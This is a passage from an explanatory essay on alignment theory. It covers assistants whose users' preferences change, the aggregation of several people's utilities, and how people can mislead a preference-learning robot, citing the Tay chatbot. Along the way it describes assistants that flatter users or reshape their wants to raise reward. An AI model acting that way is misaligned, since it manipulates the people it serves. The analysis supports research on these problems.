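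The last objective is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. Suppose that without an assistant the listener would find music worth 0.5 a day by her present taste, and that all her present music is worth 0.1 by her new taste. If the assistant plays new music on a share *x* of days, the average value by her present taste is 0.6 − 0.4*x*, which is at least 0.5 when *x* is at most a quarter. By the new taste, any such mixture is at least as good as having no assistant, so the objective allows it. It would not allow a full month of new music in a two-month plan, because *x* would be a half.

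Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to the real-time objective. The usual training of chatbots on human feedback is closer to the final one, because people judge an answer after reading it, by which time it may already have flattered or misled them.

The initial objective can lead an assistant to change someone, although it looks like the safest choice because the assistant gains nothing by making them easier to please. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Once he is a poet, he will hate it. An assistant that maximises reward by his first preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

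Parfit distinguished wants that depend on their own persistence from wants that don't. Someone who wants to swim this evening usually wants to only if she still feels like it then. The poet's ambition has no such condition, so it may still count after it disappears. An assistant that can distinguish the two kinds could drop the swim without asking once she no longer felt like it, and take the poetry more seriously. It would still have to decide how much weight to give the unhappy poet's later view.

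The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes to treat a person's past, present and future selves as a group and to take a weighted average of their values. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* applies this to becoming a parent, which may change what the parent values. The future selves deserve some weight because the decision affects them, and the past selves may deserve some because they made sacrifices that put the person where she is now. Suppose the listener's present taste has weight *w* and her later taste has the rest. Changing her taste is then worth

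0.2*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*)

a day in the long run, and leaving it alone is worth 0.6, because all her selves then agree. The change is better only if *w* is below 3/7, or about 43%. With equal weights she should keep her present taste. The method turns a clash between two verdicts into a question about weights, but someone has to choose them. It also assumes that 0.2 by one taste and 0.9 by another are on the same scale.

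Even a complete set of numbers may not be enough to decide which of a person's preferences an assistant should respect. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to see them constantly once he believed them. Most people will say that the assistant should respect his original preferences. If we replace the conspiracy theories with lessons in a subject he dislikes at first and comes to love, many people will say it should respect his later ones, though every number is the same.

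One reply is that people also have preferences about how their tastes change. The listener may be happy for a friend to teach her about opera but object to an app that quietly adjusts her playlist. If θ covered the way a change comes about, as well as the music, an assistant could treat Bob's two cases differently. Carroll and colleagues note that their own model can express such preferences only indirectly. Including these preferences in θ seems the most promising way forward, although they can also be changed by influence.

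Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct objective, even when the designers know every preference a person could have and what would produce each one. They remain cautiously optimistic because, even without a theory of how to do it, people can help friends whose preferences change.

### Adding up several people's utilities

An assistant that affects many people has to weigh their interests against each other. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell proposes that machines learn a separate model of each person's preferences, which could mean billions of models. The machines would then need a rule for combining those models.

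In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a strong argument for adding utilities up. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the four conditions for having a utility function, that the group's preferences do too, and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. If every member is indifferent between two options, the group should be too. The group's value for an option therefore depends only on the list of its members' utilities.
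2. Each member values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. The group does the same with its own utility.
3. So whenever a gamble averages the members' utilities, it must average the group's value in the same way. Apart from an added constant, only a weighted sum does this for every gamble.

If the group must also prefer any option that some members prefer and nobody opposes, every weight is positive.

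A common objection concerns fairness. Suppose two people want the only ticket to a concert equally badly. With equal weights, the sum is the same whether the assistant gives the ticket to one of them or tosses a coin. Many people think the coin toss is better. A group that agreed would violate the independence condition, since it would prefer a gamble between two equally good outcomes to either outcome. Harsanyi's defenders conclude that the group would be mistaken, while his critics conclude that independence isn't a reasonable condition for groups.

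The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Suppose a town can build a park or a library, and two residents value them like this:

| | Park | Library |
|---|---|---|
| First resident | 6 | 4 |
| Second resident | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 9 |

The park has the higher total, so the town would build it. But choices don't reveal the scale of a person's utility, so the second resident's numbers could just as well be three times as large. The totals would then be 18 for the park and 19 for the library, and the town would build the library instead.

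Designers could put everyone on a common scale by giving each person's favourite option a value of 1 and their least favourite 0, which produces a tie in this case. If they instead made each person's values add up to 1, the park would win again, by 1.04 to 0.96. Any such convention treats a resident who barely cares as if she cared as much as one who cares deeply. Russell's list of open problems includes comparing preferences between people, as well as handling the preferences of those who enjoy others' suffering or care mainly about having more than their neighbours.

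### The incentive to exaggerate

Suppose everyone does agree on a scale, and the assistant asks the residents how much they value each option. If the second resident reports 10 for the library instead of 5, the library wins by 14 to 10. She gets a result worth 5 to her instead of 4, while the true total falls from 10 to 9. The first resident can respond by reporting 20 for the park, and soon the assistant can't tell from the reports how much either resident cares.

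Voting would remove this incentive when there are only two options, but it would ignore how strongly people feel. With three or more options, voters may have reason to abandon a favourite that can't win. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, apply a 1978 theorem by Allan Gibbard to assistants that serve several people. Under broad conditions, if a rule gives everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do, it must be a lottery over rules, each of which either allows only two possible results or lets one person choose.

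In this model, each person's utility is private, and the robot tries to maximise the sum of everyone's utilities. An ordinary assistance game is fully cooperative, but this one is not, because each person wants to maximise only their own utility. Someone who would teach the robot honestly as its only user may therefore have a reason to mislead it.

Watching people instead of asking them doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a robot gardener sees three people work in a shared garden and then copies the average time they spend on the vegetables. They want it to spend 3, 4 and 8 hours a day, so if they all behave honestly, it spends 5. The person who wants 4 can get exactly that by working for

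3 × 4 − (3 + 8) = 1 hour

which makes the average 4. Fickinger and colleagues show that a standard IRL method is open to the same trick, and that a computer can work out the most effective misleading demonstration quickly. They point to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters fed it extreme messages and had it making racist remarks in less than 24 hours.

In the garden, the robot could spend the middle value, 4 hours, instead of the average, and nobody could gain by exaggerating. If the person who wants 8 hours worked for 10, the middle value would still be 4. This works because each person has one ideal amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. Fickinger and colleagues think real tasks are often more complicated. For example, somebody might want either a few herbs or a proper vegetable garden, but nothing in between.

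Another remedy from economics is to charge people for the effect of their reports on everyone else. If the second resident's report of 10 changes the result from park to library, the first resident loses 2, so the second would have to pay 2. She really gains only 1 from the change, so exaggerating would leave her worse off. But this requires measuring utility in money, and the amount people are willing to pay depends partly on how rich they are.

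### Making demonstrations count

Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot learn people's preferences from work that matters to the people doing it, an approach they call collegial. Suppose a woman values a day's work on a swimming pool at 5, on a library at 4 and on a park at 0. Each person chooses one project to work on, and then the robot joins one of the projects for a day. She expects the robot not to choose the pool. If she works for one day, pretending to prefer the library loses her 1 point but gains her 4 if it makes the robot choose the library over the park. If she has to work for six days, pretending loses her 6 points, and the robot's day of work is worth at most 5 to her. She therefore works on the pool, whatever she thinks the others will do.

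The general condition is that people give their own work more than *M*/*g* times as much weight as the robot's, where *M* is the highest possible reward and *g* is the smallest gap between anyone's best option and their next best. A lower weight also helps. In a vote with three people and three options, a voter has a reason to vote strategically under a third of the possible utility functions. This falls to a ninth when the demonstration counts as much as the result.

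The remedy works best when the robot does little. If the robot were going to work on the chosen project for a year, the woman would have to work for more than five years before she was guaranteed to do best by being honest. A very capable assistant will usually affect people's lives far more than their own demonstrations do, and people have the most reason to try to influence that kind of assistant.

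Honesty also isn't enough to find the best option. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Each honestly shows the robot their favourite, and either favourite has a total value of 0.6. The middle option has a total of 0.8, but nobody demonstrates it. An earlier version of *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* proves that in such cases the loss from missing the best option can grow in proportion to time, even if everyone is honest and perfectly rational.

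Fickinger and colleagues describe a robot that learns people's full rankings. It lets them take turns choosing an option, but carries out a given option only the first time each person chooses it. Since people would rather have good things sooner, they choose their favourite first, then their second favourite, and so on. An option gets one point for each first place, half a point for each second place and a third of a point for each third place. The robot then chooses an option at random, half the time giving every option an equal chance and half the time giving each a chance proportional to its points.

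With M options, this method's average total is at least the best possible total divided by √(M log M), up to a constant factor. Ignoring that constant, the divisor is about 21 for 100 options, whereas a purely random choice can achieve as little as a hundredth of the best total. In the example with three options, though, the robot would choose the best one only about 30% of the time, because two second places earn fewer points than a first and a third.

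Language models learn from the feedback of many people at once. In *Social Choice for AI Alignment* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, including Russell, argue that developers should use the theory of voting and collective choice to decide whose feedback to collect and how to combine it. This makes the choice of a rule for combining feedback explicit, but any such rule will still be subject to Gibbard's theorem.

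An assistant that serves several people can also raise the total by changing what they want. If it persuades the second resident that the park is worth 8 to her, the park's total rises from 10 to 14. The total is the same whether the assistant told her something true about the park that she hadn't known or wore her down with advertising.
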